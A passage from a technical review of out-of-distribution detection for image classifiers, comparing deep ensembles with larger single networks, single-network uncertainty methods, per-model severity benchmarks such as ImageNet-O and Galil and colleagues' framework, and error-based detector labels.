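Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had an accuracy of 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and about 86% on CIFAR-10.1, with nearly identical Brier scores. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network improved on one ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. The improvements were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

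A second experiment, with many more models, plotted error on shifted images against error on ordinary images for 93 single networks and 274 ensembles on ImageNet. The single networks lay almost exactly on a straight line, and the ensembles followed the same line, including those that mixed different architectures. An ensemble with extra robustness would have had a lower error on shifted images than the line predicts.

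Most results for the quality of the probabilities were similar. One exception was that ensembles had somewhat lower calibration error, by the usual measure, than expected on CIFAR-10.1.

This is strong evidence about covariate shift, but accuracy is a poorer guide to how well a model detects new classes, as Fang and colleagues showed with equally accurate networks. A single network could therefore match an ensemble's accuracy and still detect new classes much better or worse, which Abe and colleagues did not test.

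They also matched the models by accuracy rather than computation. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the computation, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. A network twice as wide therefore needs about as much computation as a four-member ensemble. If a single network had to be four times as wide to match the ensemble's accuracy, it would need about four times the ensemble's computation. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy, and that the choice may depend on the computing budget.

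### Cheaper ways to get several members

Several methods reduce the resources an ensemble needs by having its members share weights or training. The more the members share, the harder it is to keep their predictions different.

In BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, all members share one weight matrix per layer. Each member has its own two short lists of numbers, which rescale the matrix's rows and columns. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights but only 2,000 extra numbers per member. This saves memory, but each member still makes its own prediction. In the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10 described earlier, BatchEnsemble did worse than an ordinary deep ensemble.

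Packed-Ensembles, a 2023 method by Laurent and colleagues, divides each layer of one network into groups that do not exchange information. Each group acts as an ensemble member with its own random initialization. The members can become quite different, but each has less capacity than a full network.

Much like the shallow ensemble described earlier, a last-layer ensemble shares every layer except the last, so the part of the network that takes the most compute runs only once. But the members can easily learn almost the same function. One remedy is to force their weights to differ, though different weights can still produce similar predictions.

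Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, instead push apart what the members compute. Each member first turns the shared features into a short list of numbers, and a penalty during training discourages correlations between these numbers:

penalty = (1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

Here K is the number of members, D is the length of each list, and Z contains the centred lists of all members for N training images. The penalty is zero when every number has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with all the others.

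On a small CIFAR-10 network, the penalty brought the members' predictions much closer to the diversity of a ten-member deep ensemble, but not all the way:

| | Prediction variance on ID images (× 10⁻³) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer ensemble, weights forced apart | 0.05 | 13.5 |
| Last-layer ensemble, covariance penalty | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 3.5 |

On a stronger ResNet-18, the AUROC of mutual information on near-OOD data was 85.8% with the penalty and 84.3% with the weights forced apart. On far-OOD data, it was 91.2% and 89.2%. On a larger network, the penalty clearly helped only on far-OOD data. Both results compare the method with another last-layer ensemble, so they do not show that it detects OOD data as well as a deep ensemble. All members also depend on the same features, so if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar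 one, no set of final layers can tell the two apart.

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, creates members from a single trained network without training it again:

1. Make a random change to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Run some of the training images through the changed layer.
3. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs for these images stay close to those of the original network.
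4. Repeat with other random changes to get more members, and average their predictions.

A constructed example with one hidden unit shows why the members can agree near the training data but differ on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the original network computes tanh(x), which is close to x near zero and levels off at 1 for large x, and a new member computes tanh(1.1x) instead. If all the training inputs are near zero, this change makes the unit's values about 10% larger on them, and the next layer can correct it by dividing by 1.1. For large x, both versions of the unit give about 1, so the same correction lowers the new member's output to about 0.91, which is 9% below the original's.

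The correction fails only where the training images do not predict the effect of the random change, so Quint points out that an OOD input can still produce little disagreement. In comparisons with deep ensembles, the method needed much less computation to create members and much less space to store them. Each additional member still adds computation at prediction time, although the members can share the computation before the first changed layer.

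### Single-network methods from 2026

Other methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty with one network and one prediction. Hofman and colleagues do this with a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single one. Earlier methods built such sets from several trained networks. Theirs needs only the logits of one, in a procedure they call decalibration:

1. Add a constant t to the logit of one class, such as "cat", for every training image. This changes how well the predictions fit the training labels.
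2. Find the lowest and highest t at which the likelihood of the training labels is still at least a fraction α of its original value.
3. Add these two values to the "cat" logit of a new image, which gives the lowest and highest plausible probability of "cat".
4. Do the same for every other class, and use the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the resulting set as the OOD score.

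Hofman and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The credal ensemble in the table uses ordinary, independently trained networks, like a deep ensemble, but records the lowest and highest probability that any member assigns to each class. The evidential network and DDU are other single-network methods. DDU fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, much like the Mahalanobis detector.

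| AUROC (%) | Networks | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Places365 | Clothing | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration, α = 0.95 | 1 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 82.6 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 88.7 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 86.6 |
| DDU | 1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 89.2 | 96.9 |
| Credal ensemble | 5 | 90.5 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
| Credal ensemble | 20 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |

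Decalibration scored 3 to 6 points below the five-member ensemble on every dataset, with about a fifth of the training compute. Its performance also depends strongly on α. On house numbers, its AUROC was 74.4% with α = 0.8 and only 30.3% with α = 0.4. Because it uses only logits, it should also be compared with MSP and the energy score on the same network, which would show whether building a credal set improves on these simpler scores.

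DDU beat even the 20-member ensemble on house numbers, Places365 and ImageNet. Its scores on the last two may partly reflect resizing artefacts. On CIFAR-100, whose images need no resizing, the five-member ensemble beat all three single-network methods. The ensemble's score was based on disagreement among its members, while DDU's was based on features, so the differences in the table may come from the choice of score as well as the number of networks.

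The evidential network in the table belongs to a family of methods that predict a distribution over possible class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. With two classes, the Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both have an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). Under (1, 1), every split between the classes is equally plausible, while (100, 100) puts almost all its weight near an even split. The variance is about 67 times larger for (1, 1), so variance can indicate missing knowledge even when the average prediction is the same.

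Yoon and Kim extend this idea with MoDEX, which they describe as a courtroom where an advocate for each class argues from the same evidence. The network predicts shared evidence α, an extra amount τₖ that favours class k, and a weight ωₖ for each advocate. The result is a mixture of Dirichlet distributions:

Σₖ ωₖ Dirichlet(α + τₖeₖ)

The vector eₖ is 1 for class k and 0 for every other class, so each advocate adds evidence only for its own class. The OOD score is the total variance of the mixture. It combines the uncertainty within each advocate's distribution with the differences between advocates, so it resembles an ensemble's uncertainty but needs only one network. The extra outputs add 0.9% to the number of weights in the CIFAR-10 network. Prediction took 13.9 milliseconds per batch, compared with 34.9 for the five-member deep ensemble.

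| CIFAR-10 classifier (%) | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | 88.5 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| F-EDL, an earlier extension | 91.2 | 86.4 | 93.7 |
| MoDEX | 92.5 | 87.5 | 94.0 |

MoDEX had the best results of the evidential methods, but its lead over F-EDL on images of house numbers was smaller than the variation between runs. MoDEX was also the most accurate classifier, which may explain part of its advantage. Yoon and Kim's main comparison covers evidential methods and dropout, and copies its baseline figures from earlier papers.

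MoDEX's 94.0% on house numbers and the five-member credal ensemble's 94.3% come from different papers, so they do not show that the two methods perform equally well. With the same ID and OOD data, the standard evidential network scored 81.1% in Yoon and Kim's table and 93.8% in Hofman and colleagues'. The two papers used different networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and probably trained them differently. The resulting gap of almost 13 points for the same method is far larger than the 0.3-point difference between MoDEX and the ensemble.

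### Disagreement may shrink as networks grow

Larger networks could also weaken one of the signals that an ensemble provides, the disagreement between its members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a simple case in which each member is itself a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value and the disagreement between them disappears.

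Suppose that for some image each network gives a class a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. The standard deviation is 0.4 between single networks, 0.2 between averages of four networks, and 0.1 between averages of 16, although the individual networks disagree just as much in each case. If disagreement is measured by mutual information, the total is exactly the sum of the disagreement between the averaged groups and the disagreement within them, so using larger groups only moves disagreement from between groups to within them.

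Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, splitting them into groups that ranged in size from one network to 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information computed across them shrank on images of house numbers, and its AUROC as an OOD score slowly fell. Part of that fall may be due to having fewer groups, since the predictions of only two groups give a rough measure of disagreement.

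The more speculative claim is that a large network already behaves like an ensemble internally. Its wide layers combine the outputs of many units, which may average out their differences as an ensemble does. If so, an ensemble of large networks would resemble Kirsch's groups, and its members would disagree little even on unfamiliar inputs.

To test this, Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of small networks on handwritten digits and made their layers up to 64 times wider. Accuracy stayed about the same and mutual information fell, as predicted, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. Disagreement can therefore shrink everywhere without making detection worse. However, Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch repeated, found that wider networks were clearly worse at detection on CIFAR-10.

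Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different sets of weights. Together, they recovered much of the mutual information of a real ensemble, which fits the idea of a hidden ensemble. But their entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original wide network's. Kirsch notes that the experiments do not prove that hidden averaging causes the loss of disagreement. The digit networks are also tiny by current standards, so applying the result to very large models is an extrapolation.

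If ensemble members do disagree less as networks get larger, mutual information would become less effective as a detection score than the other scores would. Scores that average the members' confidence could still benefit from an ensemble of large networks.

### A comparison at matched cost

A fair test needs two single networks, because a network that costs the same as the ensemble will usually not have exactly the same accuracy. For a four-member ensemble, the test could run as follows:

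1. Train the four members with one fixed recipe. Use the same data, augmentation and effort in tuning for every single network.
2. Train a larger network that needs the same total computation as the ensemble, both in training and in prediction. A network about twice as wide is a reasonable starting point.
3. Train another single network, of whatever size is needed, to match the ensemble's accuracy on ID images.
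4. Apply the same post-hoc scores to all three, including MSP, energy and at least one feature-based score. For the ensemble, compute each score separately for every member and then average. Report mutual information separately, because a single network has no equivalent.
5. Test on near-OOD and far-OOD classes, and report covariate shift separately.
6. Repeat everything with new random starts, using ensembles that share no members.
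7. Report training time, memory and prediction time for each model, including the training of the base classifier.

If the ensemble beats the single network that uses equal compute but only ties with the one of equal accuracy, its advantage is that it reaches that accuracy with less compute. If it also beats the network of equal accuracy when both use the same detection score, averaging improves detection beyond what better classification explains. If the network that uses equal compute wins, a larger single network is a better use of that compute. BatchEnsemble, last-layer ensembles and Perturb and Correct can be tested the same way, but they differ in how much they save in training, memory and prediction, so each needs its own figures for all three.

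Repeating the test is slow mainly on large images. Five separate four-member ensembles require 20 networks. At the average training times Abe and colleagues report, training them would take about 60 hours on CIFAR-10 and 960 hours on ImageNet, not counting the larger networks.

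## Should the difficulty of the test be set separately for each model?

The comparison at matched compute runs every model on the same OOD images. This works well unless someone chose the images by looking at one model's mistakes, which makes the test harder for that model than for the others. One solution is to use each model's confidence to determine which OOD classes count as hard for it. Whether an image is OOD still depends only on its class, but two models are no longer tested on the same images at a given level of difficulty.

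### ImageNet-O comes from one network's mistakes

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-O because earlier OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, such as textures and scenes, looked very different from the training data. They started from the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes and removed the 1,000 standard ones. They kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those 1,000 classes, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand.

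Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by AUPR, with OOD as the positive class. The test has 10,000 ID images, 50 from each of 200 classes, and 2,000 OOD images, so guessing gives 2,000/12,000, or 16.7%. With MSP, ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance, as one would expect on images chosen to fool it. Other networks also did badly, with DenseNet-121 scoring 16.1%, ResNet-152 18.0%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, 24.8%. The team concluded that different architectures share the same weaknesses.

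A test can reveal shared weaknesses and still be unfair to one model. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, and each is overconfident on 10% of all OOD images. If we test them only on images that fool A, A fails on every image. B fails on 10% of them if its mistakes are independent of A's, and on half of them if it shares half of A's mistakes. B's score therefore depends partly on how similar its mistakes are to A's.

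Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 public ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O. ResNet-50 scored worst, and many of the others did quite well. They point out that ImageNet-O has only hard images, so it doesn't test models on easier ones.

In a newer comparison, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tried 21 post-hoc detectors on each of eight classifiers, ResNet-50 still comes last. The best AUROC on ImageNet-O was 79.5% for ResNet-50 and between 91.5% and 95.8% for the other seven. The way the images were selected probably explains only part of this gap. Five of the other seven classifiers had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of the large collection that ImageNet-O was drawn from, so they had probably seen many of the OOD classes. Hendrycks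 and colleagues had advised against such training because it makes the test trivial.

### How to build a separate test for each model

Galil and colleagues build a new set of tests for every combination of a classifier and a confidence score. For an ImageNet classifier with MSP, the procedure is:

1. Take the classes of ImageNet-21k and remove those that overlap with the 1,000 known ones.
2. Draw 200 images from each remaining class. Use 150 to estimate how hard the class is and keep 50 for the test.
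3. Run the classifier on the 150 images and average its confidence. This average is the severity score of the class: s(class) = (1/150) Σ S(x).
4. Sort the classes from the lowest score to the highest. A high score means that the classifier tends to mistake the class for something familiar.
5. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time. Each position of the window gives a group of classes with similar scores.
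6. Choose 11 of these groups, at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
7. For each level, calculate the AUROC between ImageNet's validation images and the 50 test images from each class in the group.

For example, if 20,000 OOD classes were left after filtering, level 0 would contain classes 1 to 1,000 of the sorted list, level 5 classes 9,501 to 10,500, and level 10 classes 19,001 to 20,000. Each group has 1,000 classes because ImageNet does, and the 50 test images per class match ImageNet's validation set.

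The procedure uses separate images for sorting and testing because some classes get a high score by chance. If a class's 150 sorting images happen to be unusually confusing, the class moves up the list, but its 50 test images will probably be more typical. Testing on the sorting images would make the hardest level look harder than it is.

Most of the filtering is based on the meanings of the class names. Galil and colleagues remove "bear" because it includes the known class "brown bear", and "pool table" because pictures of one usually show a pool ball, which is a known class. They also remove a second copy of "hen" and any class with fewer than 200 images.

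It is harder to decide whether to keep classes that only look like known ones. The viceroy butterfly differs from the monarch, a known class, by a black line across its hindwings. All 525 models labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. A cue ball and a ping-pong ball also look nearly the same. Galil and colleagues keep lookalike species by default, as extremely hard cases, but their code lets users exclude them. Users can also choose whether to include lookalike objects.

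With several levels, users can focus on the ones that matter to them. Galil and colleagues suggest that an entertainment app might need good results mainly at the middle level, while a medical system might need them at level 10. But the levels only describe difficulty within ImageNet-21k. If most of the unfamiliar images from a hospital's scanner are of one kind, that kind could fall at any level.

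### What the 525 classifiers showed

AUROC fell for every model as severity increased and was close to chance at level 10. ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, was the best model at every level.

More accurate classifiers tended to detect better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and mean AUROC over the levels. At levels 0 to 8 the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.73, but among the most accurate fifth of the models it dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43. Among these models, detection correlated more strongly, between 0.54 and 0.77, with how well a model's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones on ID images. The weaker link at high accuracy fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a poor predictor of detection once a ResNet-50 is more accurate than the original.

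Galil and colleagues also compared models that differed in only one part of their training. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, gave the largest improvement at most levels above 3. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k helped more at levels 0 to 3. Since the OOD classes also come from ImageNet-21k, some of this gain may come from pre-training on those classes.

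Changing the confidence score affected models very differently. ODIN beat MSP for most models but was worse for others. For ViT-L/32-384, it improved AUROC by only 0.4% at severity level 0 but by 9% at level 10, while for some other models its effect became worse as severity increased. Galil and colleagues chose one group of ODIN settings using seven of the models and applied it to all of them, so tuning ODIN for each model might remove some of the losses.

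The maximum logit was worse than MSP for most models, but it improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%, which gave the best result of any combination in the study. Averaging over all models would have hidden this gain. The ODIN and maximum logit results are consistent with other evidence that the best detector depends on the classifier.

Galil and colleagues found that most OOD classes reached each severity level for at least one model, and they conclude that the difficulty of a class usually depends on the model. The viceroy was one exception, at level 10 for most or all models. The spread across levels is weaker evidence than it seems, because one unusual model among the 525 is enough to put a class at an unexpected level. The order of difficulty could still be much the same for two typical models, so the correlation between their orders would be a better measure of how much difficulty varies.

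The models ranked similarly at neighbouring levels, with a correlation of 0.99 between the rankings at levels 4 and 5, so Galil and colleagues consider a few levels usually enough for choosing a model. The ranking at level 10, however, had a correlation of only 0.58 with that at level 5 and 0.38 with that at level 0. The best version of CLIP, for example, had a higher mean AUROC over all levels than 96% of the other models, but was below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect that CLIP confuses classes with similar names, such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly", because it compares images with text.

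Some of the difficulty at level 10 may come from faulty test images. In the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, 38.2% of the framework's images showed a known class. One supposedly unknown class was "orange, orange tree", although "orange" is a known class. Good classifiers are confident on such images, so sorting by confidence tends to put these classes in the hardest levels. A score near chance at level 10 therefore does not by itself show that a detector has failed.

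The study did not include deep ensembles. The closest method was dropout, which averaged 30 predictions from one network and used the entropy of the average. Dropout beat MSP, especially at low severity. But the entropy of a single prediction also beat MSP in most cases, and dropout improved on that only slightly, so most of dropout's gain seems to come from using entropy as the score.

A deep ensemble would need its own severity levels. Testing it on the classes that are hardest for one of its members would give it an unfair advantage, because that member would happen to be overconfident on many of those classes, while the other members may be less confident and lower the average confidence. The ensemble's own level 10 would contain more classes on which most members are confidently wrong, and averaging helps least on those.

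### Can scores from different tests rank the models?

If each model has its own test, a higher score could mean a better model or an easier test. Galil and colleagues argue that scores at level 10 are still comparable. Let Z be the group of classes at level 10 for model A, and K the group at level 10 for model B. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose A's AUROC on Z is higher than B's AUROC on K.
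2. Z is the hardest group for A, so A's AUROC on K is at least as high as its AUROC on Z.
3. Therefore A's AUROC on K is higher than B's, so A is better than B on the same classes.

Step 2 assumes that the group with the highest mean confidence also has the lowest AUROC. The procedure does not guarantee this, because AUROC depends on the order of the confidences, not on their mean.

The argument can fail. Suppose there are two OOD classes, X and Y, and each severity group contains one of them. Both models give every ID image a confidence of 0.8.

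| | Class X | Class Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, confidence | always 0.7 | 0.9 half the time, otherwise 0.1 |
| Model A, mean | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Model A, AUROC | 100% | 50% |
| Model B, confidence | always 0.6 | 0.9 a fifth of the time, otherwise 0.7 |
| Model B, mean | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Model B, AUROC | 100% | 80% |

Model A has a higher mean confidence on X than on Y, so the procedure makes X its hardest class, although A detects X perfectly. The hardest class for B is Y. A scores 100% on its hardest class and B scores 80% on its own, so the separate tests rank A first. But B is as good as A on X and much better on Y, where A scores only 50%, so the argument's conclusion that A is better than B on Y is false.

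The mean is probably a better guide than this example suggests. Many odd classes average out in a group of 1,000, and AUROC fell with severity for all 525 models. But step 2 requires level 10 to be the hardest possible group, and a downward trend does not show that it is.

Sorting the classes by AUROC instead of mean confidence fixes the argument. All classes have the same number of test images, so the AUROC of a group is the average of its classes' AUROCs. The 1,000 classes with the lowest AUROCs therefore form the hardest possible group of that size, and step 2 holds, apart from errors in estimating each class's AUROC from 150 images.

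Even the repaired argument is only about the models' worst results. Suppose A scores 70% on Z and 72% on K, while B scores 99% on Z and 65% on K. A has the better worst result, 70% against 65%, and beats B on K. But B is far better on Z and has a higher average, 82% against 71%. A user who cares most about the worst case might choose A, while most others would choose B.

Galil and colleagues make a similar argument for level 0, the easiest group, but not for levels 1 to 9. A model's middle group is neither its hardest nor its easiest, so the model's score on that group doesn't limit what it could score on another model's middle group.

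The mean over all 11 levels is easier to compare between models. The levels are evenly spaced along each model's sorted list, and every list contains the same classes. With 20,000 classes, the levels would include 11,000 of them, from the easiest to the hardest, so the mean is close to what the model would score on all the classes. Averaging removes most of the differences between the tests, so the correlation of 0.65 with accuracy is more reliable than a ranking at one level.

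### OpenOOD's objections

Zhang and colleagues agree that ImageNet-O gives biased results but still prefer one fixed test for all models. They object that the framework takes too much computation and uses different images for each detector.

They write that the procedure has to go through nearly all the images in ImageNet-21k. This seems too high, since the procedure uses at most 200 images per class. With 20,000 classes, that is 4 million of the collection's roughly 14 million images. Sorting the classes would take 3 million images, and testing all 11 levels another 550,000. This is about the same as three passes through ImageNet's training set, without updating the weights, so it takes much less computation than training the classifier. But it still uses more than 25 times as many images as OpenOOD's own ImageNet test, which has roughly 130,000.

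Several detectors can share one run of the classifier. One can save its logits and features, then compute MSP, energy or nearest-neighbour scores from them. ODIN and dropout still require running the classifier on the images again. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features per image, saving the features of all 4 million images would take about 33 gigabytes. Galil and colleagues have also published finished tests for their 525 classifiers, but only with MSP as the confidence score.

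The objection about different images is more serious. Zhang and colleagues give the example of MSP and ASH on the same classifier. The two detectors assign different scores, so each gets its own easiest and hardest classes. If ASH then scores 5 points higher than MSP at level 10, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from ASH and how much from the classes.

Using the levels from MSP for every detector would test them all on the same images, but it would recreate the problem with ImageNet-O. Level 10 would contain the classes that are hardest for MSP, so other detectors would have an advantage. Galil and colleagues therefore built new levels for each score.

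It is better to test both detectors on both sets of levels. If ASH beats MSP on the classes hardest for MSP and on those hardest for ASH, the result does not depend on which detector's mistakes define the test. If each detector loses on its own hardest classes and wins on the other's, the selection of classes may explain the difference. The same check works for two classifiers, or for a deep ensemble and a larger single network. Ten models would each have to be evaluated on ten sets of levels, but with saved outputs this would take little extra computation.

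Difficulty can also be defined without using the tested model, for example by similarity in meaning, as in the benchmark by Recalcati and colleagues. Every model then gets the same images, but similarity in meaning is an imperfect guide to how alike images look, as with the cue ball and the ping-pong ball.

OpenOOD's test is not completely independent of models either, since Zhang and colleagues used detectors' results to separate near-OOD from far-OOD datasets for ImageNet. This is a much smaller problem than with ImageNet-O, because they sorted whole datasets using the results of many detectors instead of selecting individual images that fooled one network. All models also get the same images, whether a dataset is labeled near-OOD or far-OOD.

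A fixed test is the better default for comparing models or detectors. Severity levels are more useful after someone has chosen a model, because they show which unfamiliar classes that model is most likely to accept. Another model would have a different list, but that does not matter for this purpose.

### The framework's images as a fixed test

Rozumnyi and colleagues use images from the framework in a different way. Their comparison includes COOD, a set of 10,350 of these images, as one fixed test for all eight classifiers, without severity levels. This makes the scores comparable but gives up the adjustment to each model. The table shows the best AUROC of the 21 detectors for five of the classifiers on ImageNet-O, COOD and their own new test, Fi-ImageNet-1k:

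| Best AUROC (%) | ImageNet-O | COOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 74.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.5 | 93.6 | 77.9 |
| ViT-B | 93.6 | 95.2 | 81.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 93.4 | 94.3 | 77.5 |
| EVA02-L | 95.8 | 96.6 | 84.2 |

ResNet-50 scored 6.9 points lower on ImageNet-O than on COOD, while none of the other seven classifiers lost more than 2.1 points. This is consistent with ImageNet-O being especially hard for ResNet-50. But scores close to 100% have less room to differ, and the best detector sometimes differed between the two tests, so the figures do not measure the bias exactly.

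The COOD scores are also surprisingly high for a test with so many known objects. If 38.2% of the images show known classes and a detector treats these like ordinary ID images, its AUROC can't exceed about 81%. All eight classifiers scored higher, so the detectors must have given many of these images lower confidence than typical ImageNet photographs, perhaps because some of the known objects are small or in the background. The limit of about 79% calculated earlier for SSB-hard depends on the same assumption, and EVA02 reached 92.7% there. These limits apply only to detectors that treat images of known objects like ordinary ID images.

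Fi-ImageNet-1k shows that a fixed test can be hard for every model without using one model's mistakes to choose the images. Rozumnyi and colleagues took the images from ImageNet's own validation set, which contains some wrong labels. For example, one picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a different fish. An earlier project that relabelled the whole validation set had assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 images. Two people examined each of these independently, using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar known classes. When they disagreed, a third person joined them, and they kept the image only if all three agreed. This left 655 images of 522 unknown classes.

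These images share ImageNet's source and style, and people had already mistaken them for known classes. The best combination of the eight classifiers and 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 64.4% on them, with ID as the positive class, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. ResNet-50 still came last by AUROC, but only 3.3 points behind the next classifier, compared with 12.0 points on ImageNet-O.

The new test also has weaknesses. With 655 images, the 95% margin of error for FPR95 can be almost 4 points either way, so the test can't separate detectors with similar scores. If ImageNet's training set contains the same labelling mistakes, the classifiers may have learned to accept some of these images. For example, a classifier trained on Denison barbs labelled "electric ray" would be following its training data when it confidently gives the fish that label.

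## Should a detector be judged on the errors of the model it protects?

Severity levels change which OOD classes count as hard for a model, but an image of an unknown class stays OOD for every model. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) makes the correct decision depend on the model. A detector should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it if not, whatever caused the mistake. The detector should therefore accept a blurry photo of a dog if the classifier labels it a dog. Under OpenOOD's full-spectrum test it should always accept the photo, and under BROAD it should always flag it.

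### Five groups of inputs

Each test input x has a true class y, and the classifier f predicts f(x). The label z states what the detector should do:

- z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y
- z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

A classifier cannot name a class it never learned, so every image of a new class gets z = −1. Images of known classes can get either label, which gives five groups:

| Group | Contents | z |
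|---|---|---|
| ID+ | ID images the classifier gets right | +1 |
| ID− | ID images it gets wrong | −1 |
| C-OOD+ | Known classes with a changed appearance, classified correctly | +1 |
| C-OOD− | Known classes with a changed appearance, misclassified | −1 |
| S-OOD | New classes | −1 |

Suppose two classifiers label the same 100 blurred photographs of known classes. Classifier A gets 90 right and classifier B gets 60 right, so a perfect detector rejects 10 images for A and 40 for B. Accepting all 100 would let through 10 errors from A or 40 from B, while rejecting all 100 would discard 90 correct answers from A or 60 from B. The images to reject also differ. Both classifiers are right on 50 to 60 images, so their z labels disagree on at least 30.

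The threshold changes too. It is usually set to accept 95% of all ID images. If the classifier gets 80 of 100 ID images right, that threshold accepts at least 15 of the 20 misclassified images. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID+ images, which is 76 of the 80. Mistakes tend to have lower confidence than correct answers, so the new threshold is usually higher and rejects more images from new classes.

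### Plain MSP is best at catching misclassified images

Averly and Chao tested ImageNet classifiers that differed in depth, training recipe, pre-training and architecture. They ran five post-hoc detectors on each: MSP, the maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients. They left out ReAct because it caps the features, which can change the classifier's predictions and therefore the labels that depend on them.

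They first showed the problem with requiring a detector to reject every image with a changed appearance. On ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 36.2% accurate, and MSP accepted 71.6% of the images. The CLIP version of the network was 60.6% accurate, and MSP accepted 92.3% of the images. Judged by that requirement, the more robust classifier looks much worse, even though it classified most of the images correctly.

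With the error-based labels, the best detector depended on the group:

- On misclassified ID images, MSP wrongly accepted the smallest share with every classifier.
- On known classes with a changed appearance, MSP was generally the best at accepting the correct predictions and rejecting the wrong ones.
- On new classes, no detector won overall. MSP tended to fall behind when the classifier was very accurate, but it was the best detector for the CLIP version of ResNet-50.

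MSP's success on misclassified images makes sense, because the classification loss trains the network to give the correct class a high probability. On new classes, MSP also gained the most from the higher threshold, which brought it level with the other detectors on a ResNet-50. A higher threshold always accepts fewer inputs, and the extra ID images it rejects are mostly misclassified, so this gain doesn't mean MSP ranks the images any better.

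More accurate classifiers generally made mistakes that were easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with TorchVision's newer recipe, which was more accurate than many of the others but worse at detecting both misclassified ID images and new classes. Krumpl and colleagues later found that models trained with such recipes were also worse at detecting new classes.

For images with a changed appearance, part of the link between detection performance and accuracy comes from how the F1 score is calculated. Averly and Chao used this score, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that the classifier got right) and recall (the share of its correct answers that the detector accepted). A detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the accuracy a, so its F1 score is 2a/(1 + a). On ImageNet-R, such a detector would score 53% with the ordinary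 ResNet-50 and 75% with the CLIP version. A higher F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier's mistakes are easier to find.

### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already proposed the same labels under the name "out-of-model-scope detection". They point out that covariate shift has no natural starting point. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any cutoff for calling these images OOD would be arbitrary, but whether a prediction is wrong can be checked against the true class labels.

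They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. In 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted all the ID images that the classifier got wrong.

This figure depends heavily on how common new classes are. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 ID images. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%, because most of the errors are then on familiar classes.

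Guérin and colleagues then compared six detectors on 54 combinations of datasets and networks, and the results differed between the two kinds of labels. Outside-the-Box, a detector that rejects inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the most errors but did not stand out at catching OOD inputs. Thresholds may explain some of the difference, since Outside-the-Box has a built-in threshold and the others used whichever threshold gave the best F1 score.

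Some safety engineers have since adopted the error-based labels. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses them to avoid defining OOD, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to aircraft that use cameras to land.

### How a risk-coverage curve works

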